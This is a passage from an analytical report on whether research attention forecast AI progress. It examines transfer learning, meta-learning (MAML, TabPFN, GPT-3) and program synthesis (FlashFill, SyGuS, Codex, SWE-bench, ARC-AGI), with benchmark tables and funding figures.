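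That comparison shows that much of the progress in transfer came as a by-product from researchers who were trying to classify ImageNet pictures more accurately. A search for papers on transfer learning would have missed most of their work. The comparison doesn't show that the specialised methods were useless, because their published results came from older networks. Kornblith and colleagues expect that combining these methods with better networks would work better still.

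The correlation of 0.99 also depended on training all the networks in the same way. For publicly released networks, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant. Some common training tricks changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point but transfer accuracy by about as much as the gap between the worst and best networks. An ImageNet leaderboard was therefore a good guide to transfer only if its networks had been trained in the same way.

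Part of the benefit came from better network designs rather than from transfer. When Kornblith and colleagues trained the same designs from scratch on the larger datasets, ImageNet accuracy still predicted the results well (r = 0.86). Pretraining added very little on two datasets of closely related categories, raising the best network's accuracy from 92.7% to 93.3% on car models and from 88.8% to 89.0% on aircraft.

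In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) questioned the value of pretraining for object detection. They trained the same detector on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, both from scratch and from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The scores below are average precision, which rewards a detector for finding objects and placing boxes around them accurately.

| Training steps on COCO | From scratch | With pretraining |
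|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

Pretraining appears to add 3.5 points at 180,000 steps, a common length for fine-tuning, but the advantage disappears with three times as many steps. Most earlier comparisons used short schedules, which favoured pretraining because a network that starts from scratch must first learn about edges and textures.

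The result holds only when there is enough data. With 10,000 training images instead of 118,000, the two detectors still scored almost the same (25.9 from scratch and 26.0 with pretraining). With 1,000 images, the detector trained from scratch scored only 3.5, or 5.4 after further tuning, compared with 9.9 for the pretrained one.

Even on the full dataset, pretraining is technical progress in the sense that it saves resources. It cut the training needed for each detector by roughly two-thirds, and thousands of users can share one pretrained network. But a benchmark that records only final accuracy would show no gain.

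He and colleagues concluded that collecting more data for the target task could be more useful than collecting more for pretraining. They noted that pretraining on 3,000 times as many images had added only about 1.5 points in object detection. *Rethinking Training from Scratch for Object Detection* (2021) replaced ImageNet with the detection dataset itself for pretraining.

This was sensible advice for object detection in 2018, but pretraining was about to succeed in language processing, where BERT had appeared a month earlier. ImageNet pretraining required people to label more than a million images, whereas a language model learns from ordinary text, which was abundant. Its training task was also close to many of the tasks people cared about. ULMFiT used a network from language modelling research, and BERT used the Transformer, which was designed for translation. Growing computing power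 then let companies scale up the same approach. A forecaster who knew the vision results well might have wrongly expected pretraining to fade.

### What paper counts could have predicted

Writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Chahal and colleagues used growth in papers to forecast progress. They compared five approaches that reduce the need for labelled data and found that the number of papers on transfer learning had grown fastest in all but two years from 2011 to 2020. They inferred that the technique was "likely to work better and be more widely used" in future.

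Their forecast was correct but late. Their data run to the end of 2020, two years after BERT, so part of the growth was probably a response to earlier gains. They also expected transfer learning to be the only one of the five to grow faster than AI research as a whole by 2023. They based that prediction on Rahkovsky and colleagues' method, which forecasts growth in papers rather than performance and had a precision of only about 10% in later use.

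The bigger problem is that they counted papers in too broad a category. It contained nine research clusters, with 8,102 papers, in which at least a tenth of the papers used "transfer learning" or one of three phrases for learning from very few examples. Such a count can show that the whole area is growing, but not whether domain adaptation or language modelling will produce the next large gain. They advised policymakers short of data to look for a related dataset to start from, but most users now start from a general-purpose model that somebody else has trained.

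Citations would not have helped either. None of the 20 most cited papers in Guth and de Campos's review was about language, although the review came out more than a year after BERT. The review grouped papers by shared references and concluded that this method could locate the research frontier but not show which parts of it were promising. A funder who divided a budget in 2016 according to citations of papers labelled "transfer learning" would probably have put very little into the work that led to BERT.

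The surge of attention to transfer learning therefore predicted progress only at the broadest level. It was a reasonable sign that reusing learned knowledge would become important. To pick the winning strand, a forecaster would have needed information that a count of transfer learning papers doesn't contain, namely that unlabelled text was plentiful, that language modelling could use it, and that computing power was growing quickly.

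### The label in 2026

The label has become an even poorer guide since then. Almost every large language model depends on pretraining followed by further training, but its developers seldom call this transfer learning. OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of research, puts transfer learning under the topic *Domain Adaptation and Few-Shot Learning*, a heading that doesn't mention pretraining. The topic's page lists 32,400 works, four times as many as Chahal and colleagues counted for 2010–2020. After Pan and Yang's survey, the next two works on the page are about batch normalisation and deep belief networks, which are general techniques for training neural networks.

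A keyword search has the opposite fault of including unrelated work. For example, Zhao and colleagues reported in 2026 that most changes to the Transformer "do not transfer", meaning that improvements found in one setting failed to appear in another. Their finding has nothing to do with reusing a trained model.

Researchers are still working on how to predict when transfer will help and when it will hurt, a question the organisers of the 1995 workshop posed. *PAS* proposes a way to estimate a model's accuracy on the target domain before running the adaptation, using the model's pretrained features to assess how similar the two domains are. No adaptation method is best on every benchmark, and adaptation can still make a model less accurate.

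## Meta-learning

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", trains a system on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Pretraining also prepares a model for new tasks, but as a by-product of learning something else. Meta-learning became popular in the late 2010s, but researchers later found in re-tests that much simpler methods did about as well on its main image benchmarks.

### How MAML works

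The best-known method is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. It trains initial network weights $\theta$ from which a few examples and a few training steps are enough to learn a new task. Each round of training has two nested updates.

In the inner update, a copy of the network takes an ordinary training step on a handful of examples from task $i$:

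$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$$

Here $L_i$ is the error on the task, $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The outer update measures the error of each adapted copy on fresh examples from the same task. It then moves the shared starting point in the direction that would have made those errors smaller:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$$

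The step size for this update is $\beta$. MAML then discards the copies and begins another round with new tasks.

An example with one weight shows how MAML differs from pretraining. Suppose the error is $\theta^2$ on task A and $4(\theta-10)^2$ on task B, and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1. Pretraining on both tasks minimises the sum of the two errors, which gives $\theta = 8$. MAML minimises the sum after one inner step, which gives $\theta = 2$. From 2, one step takes the weight to 1.6 for task A and 8.4 for task B, and the total error is 12.8, compared with 41.6 after one step from 8. MAML starts closer to the solution for task A because one step covers 80% of the distance to the solution for task B but only 20% for task A.

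Finn and colleagues tested MAML on sine waves of different heights and phases. Given only five points from a new wave, all in one half of the range, the MAML network could infer the shape of the other half. A network pretrained on all the waves together failed, because the same input had a different correct output for each wave.

### Rising scores and the size of the subfield

The main benchmark was miniImageNet, which has 100 classes from ImageNet with 600 small images each. Researchers usually train on 64 classes, tune on 16 and test on the remaining 20. Each test task has five new classes with one or five labelled images of each, so random guessing scores 20%. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) collected the published scores in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, and some of them appear below as percentages.

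| Method | Network | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Networks (2016) | 4 layers | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| MAML (2017) | 4 layers | 48.7 | 63.1 |
| TADAM (2018) | ResNet-12 | 58.5 | 76.7 |
| MetaOptNet (2019) | ResNet-12 | 62.6 | 78.6 |

Scores rose by about 20 points in three years, but the networks also became larger.

ICLR conference submissions give a rough idea of the subfield's size, though only as totals over several years. *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022) describes a sample of 5,313 submissions from 2017 to 2022, of which 2.1% listed meta-learning as a keyword. *Learning representations of learning representations* (González-Márquez and Kobak, 2024) covers 24,445 submissions from 2017 to 2024. The keyword's two spellings appeared 422 times, so at most 1.7% of these submissions used it. If the two samples are comparable, the share fell in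 2023 and 2024. The number of papers may not have fallen, since the conference was growing quickly. By 2024, ICLR grouped meta-learning with transfer and lifelong learning in one area, which had 375 papers according to *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024).

### What the re-tests found

MAML's lead over ordinary fine-tuning was partly due to a weak baseline. Finn and colleagues took their fine-tuning scores from an earlier paper. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (2019), Chen, Wang and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves with the same four-layer network. Their plain baseline trains an ordinary classifier on the 64 training classes, freezes it, and trains a new last layer on the few labelled examples.

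| miniImageNet accuracy (%) | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, as listed by Finn and colleagues | 28.9 | 49.8 |
| MAML, as reported by Finn and colleagues | 48.7 | 63.1 |
| Plain baseline, re-test | 42.1 | 62.5 |
| MAML, re-test | 46.5 | 62.7 |
| Baseline++, re-test | 48.2 | 66.4 |

MAML's lead over the baseline fell from 19.8 points to 4.4 with one example per class, and from 13.3 to 0.2 with five. Much of the change came from data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images), which raised the baseline's five-example score by eight points. Baseline++, which classifies an image by the angle between its features and those of each class, beat MAML in both settings.

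The plain baseline did even better when the test images came from a different dataset. Chen and colleagues trained larger networks on miniImageNet and tested them on bird species with five examples each. The baseline scored 65.6%, the best specialised method 62.0% and MAML 51.3%. MAML improved substantially when it took 100 steps on the new examples instead of a few, so Chen and colleagues still saw promise in learning how to adapt.

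MAML also turned out to do little fast learning. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu et al., 2019) trained networks with MAML and then let only the last layer adapt to the test tasks. Accuracy with one example barely changed, from 46.9% to 46.3%. With five examples it fell from 63.1% to 61.0%, so adapting the other layers helped a little. The outer update had mainly produced features that worked on new classes without further change.

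Raghu and colleagues then removed the inner update for all layers but the last during training as well. This simpler method, ANIL, scored 46.7% and 61.5% and made each training step 1.7 times as fast. Finn and colleagues had already noted that good general features might need changes mainly in the top layer.

Ordinary pretraining might be enough if performance depends mostly on good features. Tian and colleagues trained a ResNet-12 to classify all the training classes at once, froze it, and fitted a simple linear classifier to each test task. This method scored 62.0% with one example and 79.6% with five, about level with MetaOptNet. Training a second, identical network to imitate the first raised the scores to 64.8% and 82.1%, ahead of every specialised method in their comparison. *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2019) had already found that simple fine-tuning could match or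 beat existing methods, although its fine-tuning also used the unlabelled test images.

Larger networks could explain about half of the 13.9-point rise in the published record between MAML and MetaOptNet. With one example, Tian and colleagues' plain method scored 55.3% using a four-layer network, 6.8 points less than it did using ResNet-12.

Tian and colleagues suggest that plain training works because the tasks can be combined. The 64 training classes make about 7.6 million groups of five, but a network that learns to tell all 64 apart has learned what it needs for every group. Sine waves can't be combined this way because their correct outputs conflict. This can't be the whole explanation, though, since networks pretrained without any labels did nearly as well as those pretrained with labels (56.1% and 57.6% with one example, using a different network).

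### A harder benchmark and the defenders' replies

*Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) gave meta-learning a broader test by combining ten image datasets, including ones of aircraft, fungi and traffic signs, and varying the number of classes and examples. It ranked seven methods on each dataset and averaged the ranks, so a lower average is better.

| Method | Trained on ImageNet only | Trained on several datasets |
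|---|---|---|
| Proto-MAML | 1.85 | 1.5 |
| Prototypical Networks | 2.65 | 2.85 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| MAML | 3.7 | 4.25 |

Prototypical Networks assign an image to the class whose average features are closest, and Proto-MAML uses those averages to initialize MAML's last layer. The best meta-learning method beat fine-tuning, but fine-tuning beat MAML. These rankings also depended on hyperparameter choices. Shortly before publication, Triantafillou and colleagues significantly improved MAML's results by using a larger step size for its inner update.

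To measure the benefit of training task by task, Triantafillou and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers and used the specialised methods only at test time. Full meta-learning usually did slightly better than this when the training images came from ImageNet alone. With several training datasets, the improvement often disappeared, and meta-learning sometimes did worse. A year later, Tian and colleagues' plain method, trained only on ImageNet, averaged 68.0% on the ten datasets. The average of the best earlier result on each dataset, regardless of method, was 60.9%.

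Defenders replied that these comparisons were unfair or too narrow. Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, compared MAML with pretraining across 21 benchmarks, using the same network and optimiser and training both fully. Pretraining did better by an average of 0.09 standard deviations on benchmarks with similar tasks, and MAML did better by an average of 0.105 on those with more varied tasks. By their usual conversion, that is about 1.5 and 1.8 percentage points.

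The averages hide large differences in both directions. Pretraining was ahead by up to 1.2 standard deviations on flowers, and MAML was ahead by up to 1.0 on aircraft. Miranda and colleagues also left out comparisons in which the methods differed by less than one percentage point, which made up more than half of the comparisons in the main test on varied tasks. Their results are good evidence that pretraining doesn't always win, but they give little reason to expect large gains from MAML.

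Other replies concern uses where reusing features may not be enough. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes BOIL, which freezes the last layer and adapts the others, the opposite of ANIL. BOIL beat MAML and ANIL on test images from a new dataset. Tian and colleagues themselves said their results did not negate meta-learning, because it covers much more than few-shot image classification. In reinforcement learning, for example, Finn and colleagues had found that MAML helped simulated robots adapt to a new direction or speed within a few updates, while ordinary pretraining was sometimes worse than starting from random weights.

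### Few-shot learning in GPT-3

Few-shot ability soon came from work outside the subfield. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in May 2020, could learn a task from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. To sort complaints by department, for instance, a user can supply a few dozen labelled complaints followed by a new one, and the model labels the new one without any change to its weights.

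*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-3 with no examples, with one, and with several, typically 10 to 100. Across 42 benchmarks, larger models gained more from examples than smaller ones did. On some tests the examples added little. GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85.0 with several on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in ordinary text, without MAML or any collection of artificial few-shot tasks.

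Researchers disagree about whether learning within a prompt is meta-learning. Brown and colleagues said it was, and described it as the inner loop and pretraining as the outer loop. Ordinary text contains repeated patterns, such as lists of translations, so a model can predict the next word better if it picks up a pattern from the preceding lines.

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argue that the examples in a prompt act much like a training update. In their experiments, in-context learning and explicit fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour in similar ways, though this doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) found that GPT-3 learned new tasks better after seeing earlier tasks of the same kind in its prompt. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that the learning procedure inside the prompt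 can differ from the one that trained the network, so a model trained with small weight updates can still learn quickly from its prompt.

Triantafillou and colleagues use a stricter definition that excludes GPT-3, calling a model a meta-learner only if its training consists of many sampled few-shot tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes a middle position. It calls in-context learning a "static form of metalearning" because the examples leave the weights unchanged. It also treats the pretrained model as the inner loop and the examples as guiding the outer loop, the reverse of Brown and colleagues' description.

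How to judge the surge of attention to meta-learning depends on how the term is defined. If it means the ability to learn new tasks from a few examples, GPT-3 achieved the subfield's goal, but with methods that most meta-learning papers were not studying. If it means training on sampled tasks, GPT-3 was a success for a different subfield. The broader definition makes more sense for a funder who wants the ability to learn from a few examples, but it gives no reason to credit MAML or its variants with producing that ability.

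A forecaster who trusted an early benchmark comparison would even have bet against the design that later worked. Before MAML, several groups had trained networks with memory to read a task's examples in sequence and then answer, much as GPT-3 does. Finn and colleagues compared MAML with one of these networks on handwritten characters. Both got one example per character and had no image-specific layers. MAML scored 89.7% and the network with memory scored 82.8%. Reading examples in sequence later became far more powerful with larger models and more data.

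### Later successes

Training on sampled tasks eventually produced a practical success, TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables such as hospital records with one row per patient. *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026) explains that methods combining many decision trees had long been the standard for such data. TabPFN is instead a Transformer pretrained on a large collection of artificial tables, which its developers generate from random models of cause and effect.

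For each artificial table, the network receives a set of labelled rows $D$ and another row $x$, and predicts the missing label $y$. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) writes the training objective, which averages the error over many tables, as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\Phi_\theta(D,x),\,y)\right]$$

Here $P$ is the process that generated a table, $\Phi_\theta$ is the network and $L$ is the error. This is meta-learning even by the strict definition. A user gives TabPFN the labelled and unlabelled rows of a real table together and gets predictions in one pass, with no further training.

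The first version appeared in 2022 and a later one in *Nature* in 2025. *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) reports that models of this kind now often match or beat tree-based methods, though their accuracy depends heavily on the number of labelled rows. Researchers outside machine learning have also used these models. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applies two recent versions to materials such as explosives, and gets predictions in a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost, a popular tree-based method.

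Research attention grew after this success. *TabPFN-3* (2026) appeared in May, followed in September by *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), which cites a rival model from Google and extensions to time series, survival analysis and causal effect estimation. Many of these papers describe their subject as "tabular foundation models", so a count of papers labelled "meta-learning" could miss much of the growth.

Meta-learning has also succeeded in discovering learning rules. In reinforcement learning, an update rule determines how an agent changes after each batch of experience, and researchers normally design it by hand. DiscoRL, also published in *Nature* in 2025, learns the rule instead. In an inner loop, agents learn to play games using the current rule, and an outer loop adjusts the rule so that the agents it trains perform better. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports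 that the resulting rule matched or beat human-designed ones on Atari games and two other sets of games. The study also tests the rule in games where an agent's teammates are learning too.

Discovering such rules takes a lot of computation. *GREMLIN* (2026) reports that an earlier DiscoRL rule took about 34.2 billion steps of play across 57 Atari games to discover. GREMLIN follows the same procedure with about 225 million steps, roughly 150 times fewer, but its agents receive short lists of numbers instead of images, which makes learning easier. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the outer loop's gradient updates with a language model that proposes new rules as programs.

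Unlike miniImageNet, these successes had an ample supply of tasks that a network can't easily combine into one. A column of numbers can mean blood pressure in one table and rainfall in the next, much as the same input had different correct outputs for different sine waves. Artificial tables and simulated games are also easy to produce in large numbers. This explanation fits the cases, but there are only a few of them, and growing computing power probably mattered too.

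### What a forecaster could have known in 2018

By the end of 2018, a forecaster could see many new meta-learning methods and quickly improving scores on miniImageNet. There were also warning signs, since the MAML paper stated that its fine-tuning scores came from earlier work, and the newer records used larger networks. Before supporting dozens of variants, a funder could have paid for a re-test like Chen and colleagues', which used a four-layer network and did not require a large laboratory. The re-test would have shown that most of MAML's lead over fine-tuning was not real.

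GPT-3 was much harder to foresee. ULMFiT and BERT had shown in 2018 that general training on text reduced the need for labelled examples, which was a reason to expect that work outside meta-learning would advance its goal. But both still needed fine-tuning, and the benefit of including examples in a prompt became clear only with much larger models.

Paper counts would have been little help in spotting learned update rules as a research topic. *Top 8 trends from ICLR 2019* (2019) found only one paper on them at that year's conference, although well-known laboratories were already working on the idea. That paper's method took 200 hours on 256 processors to learn its rule. The article predicted many more such papers. It based this forecast on the idea and on who was pursuing it, since there was no rise in paper counts to extrapolate.

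Whether early interest in meta-learning was a good signal depends on what the forecaster predicted. A prediction that MAML and its variants would clearly beat plain training on few-shot image tasks by 2020 would have been wrong. GPT-3 would have confirmed a prediction that some AI system would learn a wide range of tasks from a few examples by then, and TabPFN would have confirmed a prediction that training across many tasks would produce a leading practical method by 2025. The patent-based forecast that meta-learning would be important for AI's future is too vague to score because it gave no specific result or date.

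## Program synthesis

Program synthesis means producing a program automatically from a description of what it should do, such as a logical formula or a set of examples. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh write in *Program Synthesis* that it has been considered the holy grail of computer science since AI began in the 1950s. It has drawn several waves of attention since then, so it has a longer record than meta-learning.

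### How a search over programs works

The subfield's best-known product is FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel that fills in a column after the user types an example or two. *Search-based Program Synthesis* (Alur, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of turning "Andrew Cencini" into "Cencini, A." The synthesiser searches for a program in a small language that can copy part of the input, insert fixed text and join pieces. At least three kinds of program fit the first example, but only one works on the next name.

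| Program | "Andrew Cencini" | "Jan Kotas" |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the fixed text "Cencini, A." | Cencini, A. | Cencini, A. |
| Copy from the eighth character to the end, then add a comma, a space, the first letter and a full stop | Cencini, A. | as, J. |
| Copy everything after the first space, then add the same ending | Cencini, A. | Kotas, J. |

The number of candidates grows quickly. The 11-character string "Cencini, A." can be cut in 10 places, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to divide it into pieces, and many pieces have several possible sources.

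*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes a synthesiser that stores all the programs matching an example in a graph instead of listing them. For an 11-character output, the graph has 12 points, one for each position before, between and after the characters, and 66 arrows, one for each stretch of text. Each arrow holds every known way to produce its stretch, so any route from the first point to the last gives a complete program. A second example produces a second graph, and the synthesiser keeps only the programs that appear in both. If several remain, it ranks programs that find a position by a pattern, such as a space, above those that count characters.

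The method behind FlashFill took less than 0.1 seconds on average and never needed more than four rounds of examples on a set of more than 100 tasks, many of them from Excel help forums. It could not express tasks that depend on meaning, such as turning a date into a day of the week. Microsoft has included FlashFill in Excel since the 2013 version, and *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) calls it the most frequently cited commercial success of programming by example.

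### Three waves of attention

In the 1970s and 1980s most researchers treated synthesis as theorem proving. Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger published an influential version in 1980. To get a sorting program, for instance, the user specifies that the output list must contain the same numbers as the input, with none larger than the next. The system proves that such a list exists for every input by showing how to construct it, then extracts the program from the proof.

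A correct proof guarantees a correct program. But according to a University of Washington course, the method needs a complete specification and enough axioms about the subject, and few software projects have either. Alur and colleagues write that automated tools for the method were hard to build and scale.

The second wave began in the 2000s and replaced proof with search. Its main public funding came in the 2010s. In 2012 the US National Science Foundation gave $10 million over five years to ExCAPE, a project with researchers at nine institutions, according to Penn Today (2012). ExCAPE supported the tools and benchmarks behind SyGuS (syntax-guided synthesis), a yearly competition that started in 2014. Each problem consists of a logical specification and a grammar of the expressions a solution may use.

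Most SyGuS solvers alternate between guessing and checking. To find the larger of two numbers, $x$ and $y$, a solver might first guess $x$. A checker finds a case where this fails, $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, and the next guess must fit that case. In an example from Alur and colleagues, the solver then tries $y$, 1 and $x + y$, and each guess fails on a new pair of numbers. The fifth guess, "if $x \leq y$ then $y$, otherwise $x$", is correct for all inputs.

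DARPA's programme, Mining and Understanding Software Enclaves (MUSE), was larger. DARPA's *MUSE* page describes a plan to analyse a collection drawn from "hundreds of billions of lines" of open-source code, store the results in a database, and use it to repair programs and create new ones. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2015) lists $4.5 million for 2014 and $8 million for 2015, and the 2017 exhibit lists $12.1 million for 2016 and $13 million for each of 2017 and 2018. These total about $51 million, though much of it was still planned spending when the documents appeared, and MUSE covered finding bugs as well as synthesis.

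One MUSE project, PLINY at Rice University, received $11 million to build a tool that would complete a programmer's draft. Engadget's *DARPA funds $11 million tool that will make coding a lot easier* (2014) compared the tool to autocomplete on a phone.

Neural networks brought the third wave. DeepCoder (Balog and colleagues, 2016) used five examples of a program's inputs and outputs to predict which operations the program would contain, so that a conventional search could try those first. A language with 30 operations has about 24 million sequences of five, but only 100,000 remain if a network can narrow the choice to ten operations. DeepCoder made search roughly ten times as fast or more, but its programs were only a few lines long.

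Much of the early work on neural synthesis went into catching up with FlashFill, a hand-built method from 2011. RobustFill (Devlin, Uesato and colleagues, 2017), which generated whole programs for the same kind of task, solved 92% of a set of real spreadsheet problems, compared with 34% for the best earlier neural method. It handled typing errors much better than FlashFill did, but the two performed about equally on clean examples. Another neural system, *Deep API Programmer* (2017), failed on 55% of the FlashFill benchmarks.

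Paper counts are available only for a small part of the subfield. *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) found four papers from 2015 and 14 from 2020 on methods that improve programs through repeated variation and selection.

### What the classical line achieved

The SyGuS competitions provide a clear record of how classical methods performed. *SyGuS-Comp 2016* (Alur, Fisman and colleagues, 2016) added tracks for programming by example. The table shows how many problems the best single solver in each track solved in the next three competitions. The counts come from three papers by Alur, Fisman and colleagues: *The 4th Competition on Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2017), *SyGuS-Comp 2018* (2019) and *The 6th Competition on Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2019).

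| Track | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, from examples | 89 of 108 | 102 of 118 | 204 of 210 |
| Binary numbers, from examples | 750 of 750 | 724 of 750 | 751 of 753 |
| Linear arithmetic | 73 of 73 | 85 of 88 | 87 of 88 |
| Loop invariants (conditions that stay true each time a loop repeats) | 65 of 74 | 115 of 127 | 592 of 829 |
| General | 407 of 569 | 448 of 598 | 696 of 886 |

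The text track improved most. Its winner in 2016 had apparently solved only 31 problems. Two of the declines are misleading. Results on binary problems fell in 2018, when the specialised solver that had solved all 750 in 2017 did not enter. The share of loop invariants solved fell in 2019, after contributors submitted 731 new problems.

Rerunning old solvers gives a fairer comparison. The 2018 version of the solver CVC4 solved 448 of that year's 598 general problems, while the 2017 version solved 398. This was real progress, but 44 of the 50 extra solutions were in one category, cryptographic circuits. No solver solved any of the 28 problems on choosing processor instructions.

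Participation did not grow along with these gains. The first competition had five kinds of solver, the 2017 competition had six solvers, and the 2018 competition had five. In 2019, four groups of developers entered, two of them with more than one version of their solver. Steady grants and shared benchmarks seem to have mattered more than the number of entrants.

The problems were also tiny compared with ordinary software. In 2014 the solvers had trouble writing a program to find the largest of more than four numbers. A year later they could do it for up to 15. That is a large improvement on the benchmark, but a beginning programmer can write one that works for a list of any length.

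### Codex and the jump in 2021

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced Codex, a GPT language model further trained on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. They tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem gives the start of a function and a description in English, and hidden tests check the answer. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none.

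Scores then rose quickly, and researchers moved to SWE-bench (Jimenez and colleagues, 2023), which uses real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. A system must edit the project's code so that hidden tests pass. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people have checked. The table gives first-attempt scores reported by the benchmarks' creators and the companies.

| Date | Benchmark | Model | Solved |
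|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | HumanEval | Codex | 28.8% |
| March 2023 | HumanEval | GPT-4 | 67.0% |
| June 2024 | HumanEval | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0% |
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | Claude 2 | 2.0% |
| October 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0% |
| November 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| April 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% |

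The SWE-bench figures overstate the gain somewhat, because the full benchmark is harder than the checked subset and the software around the models also improved. The checked subset is now nearly saturated. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, after finding faulty tests in tasks that models still failed and signs that models had seen some solutions during training. Still, no solver in the SyGuS competitions could have attempted these tasks, which involve thousands of lines of existing code and a request in plain English.

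The training data explain much of Codex's advantage. GPT-J is much smaller than GPT-3, but its training text included some code from GitHub, and it solved 11.4% of HumanEval. Chen and colleagues also found that starting from GPT-3's weights sped up training but did not improve the final score over starting from scratch. At that size, a large supply of code seems to have mattered more than prior training on general text.

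DARPA had identified this raw material seven years earlier, when MUSE planned to learn from open-source code. PLINY's purpose was close to that of GitHub Copilot, the programming assistant that used Codex. But MUSE set out to extract facts about programs and store them in a database that other tools could query, while Codex learned to predict the next piece of code. Someone who followed MUSE closely in 2014 would have been right about the data and the product, but probably wrong about the method.

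### Which ingredients came from the subfield

Program synthesis researchers had long used examples and tests as specifications, generating many candidate programs and discarding the ones that failed. Codex's results show how much this method can improve a language model's performance. Chen and colleagues trained a version called Codex-S on additional standalone functions and drew 100 answers to each HumanEval problem.

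| How Codex-S chose its answer | Solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 37.7% |
| The answer the model rated most probable, out of 100 | 44.5% |
| Any of the 100 answers that passed the hidden tests | 77.5% |

The last row is an upper limit, since users seldom have such complete tests. But the 33-point gap between the last two rows shows that the model often produced a correct program and failed to identify it.

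AlphaCode, from Yujia Li and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), turned this idea into a working system for programming contests. A transformer generated up to a million programs for each problem. AlphaCode ran them on the few example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99%. It then grouped the remaining programs by their outputs on new inputs and submitted at most ten, starting with the largest groups. In simulated entries to ten contests, its average rank was in the top 54.3%, about the level of a median competitor.

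The grouping step closely resembles an older technique. Alur and colleagues describe solvers that discard an expression if it gives the same results as an earlier one on every example so far. Both methods avoid repeating work on programs that look different but behave the same.

Tests later became part of training too. DeepSeek-R1's developers, for instance, rewarded the model when its programs passed tests. A coding agent that runs tests, reads the errors and revises its code follows much the same loop as a SyGuS solver. However, passing a set of tests is weaker evidence of correctness than a proof that covers all inputs.

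Language models gave program synthesis three things it had lacked for decades: the ability to interpret requests in English, knowledge of ordinary programming languages and libraries, and good estimates of which programs are likely. FlashFill needed a specially designed language because a blind search through a full programming language would never finish. A model that proposes plausible Python makes the search short enough to be practical.

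How much credit the subfield deserves for the rest is debatable. Long before SyGuS, programmers were writing tests and fixing code until it passed, and companies with good language models would probably have tried drawing many samples anyway.

### ARC-AGI as a second test

Programming benchmarks naturally favour systems that write programs, but ARC-AGI, which François Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), does not require solvers to write one. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) points out how similar this is to filling a spreadsheet column from examples. Chollet argued that deep learning alone would do badly on such unfamiliar tasks and that program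 synthesis was a promising approach.

The scores below come from different hidden test sets and budgets, so small differences mean little.

| Date | Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Contest winner: search over 142 hand-written grid operations | 21% |
| June 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o writing thousands of Python programs per task | 43% |
| November 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Contest winner: language model trained further on each task's examples | 53.5% |
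| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Preview of OpenAI's o3, with a very large computing budget | 87.5% |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 3% |
| September 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Grok 4 revising written instructions | 29.4% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Leading models at launch | Under 1% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

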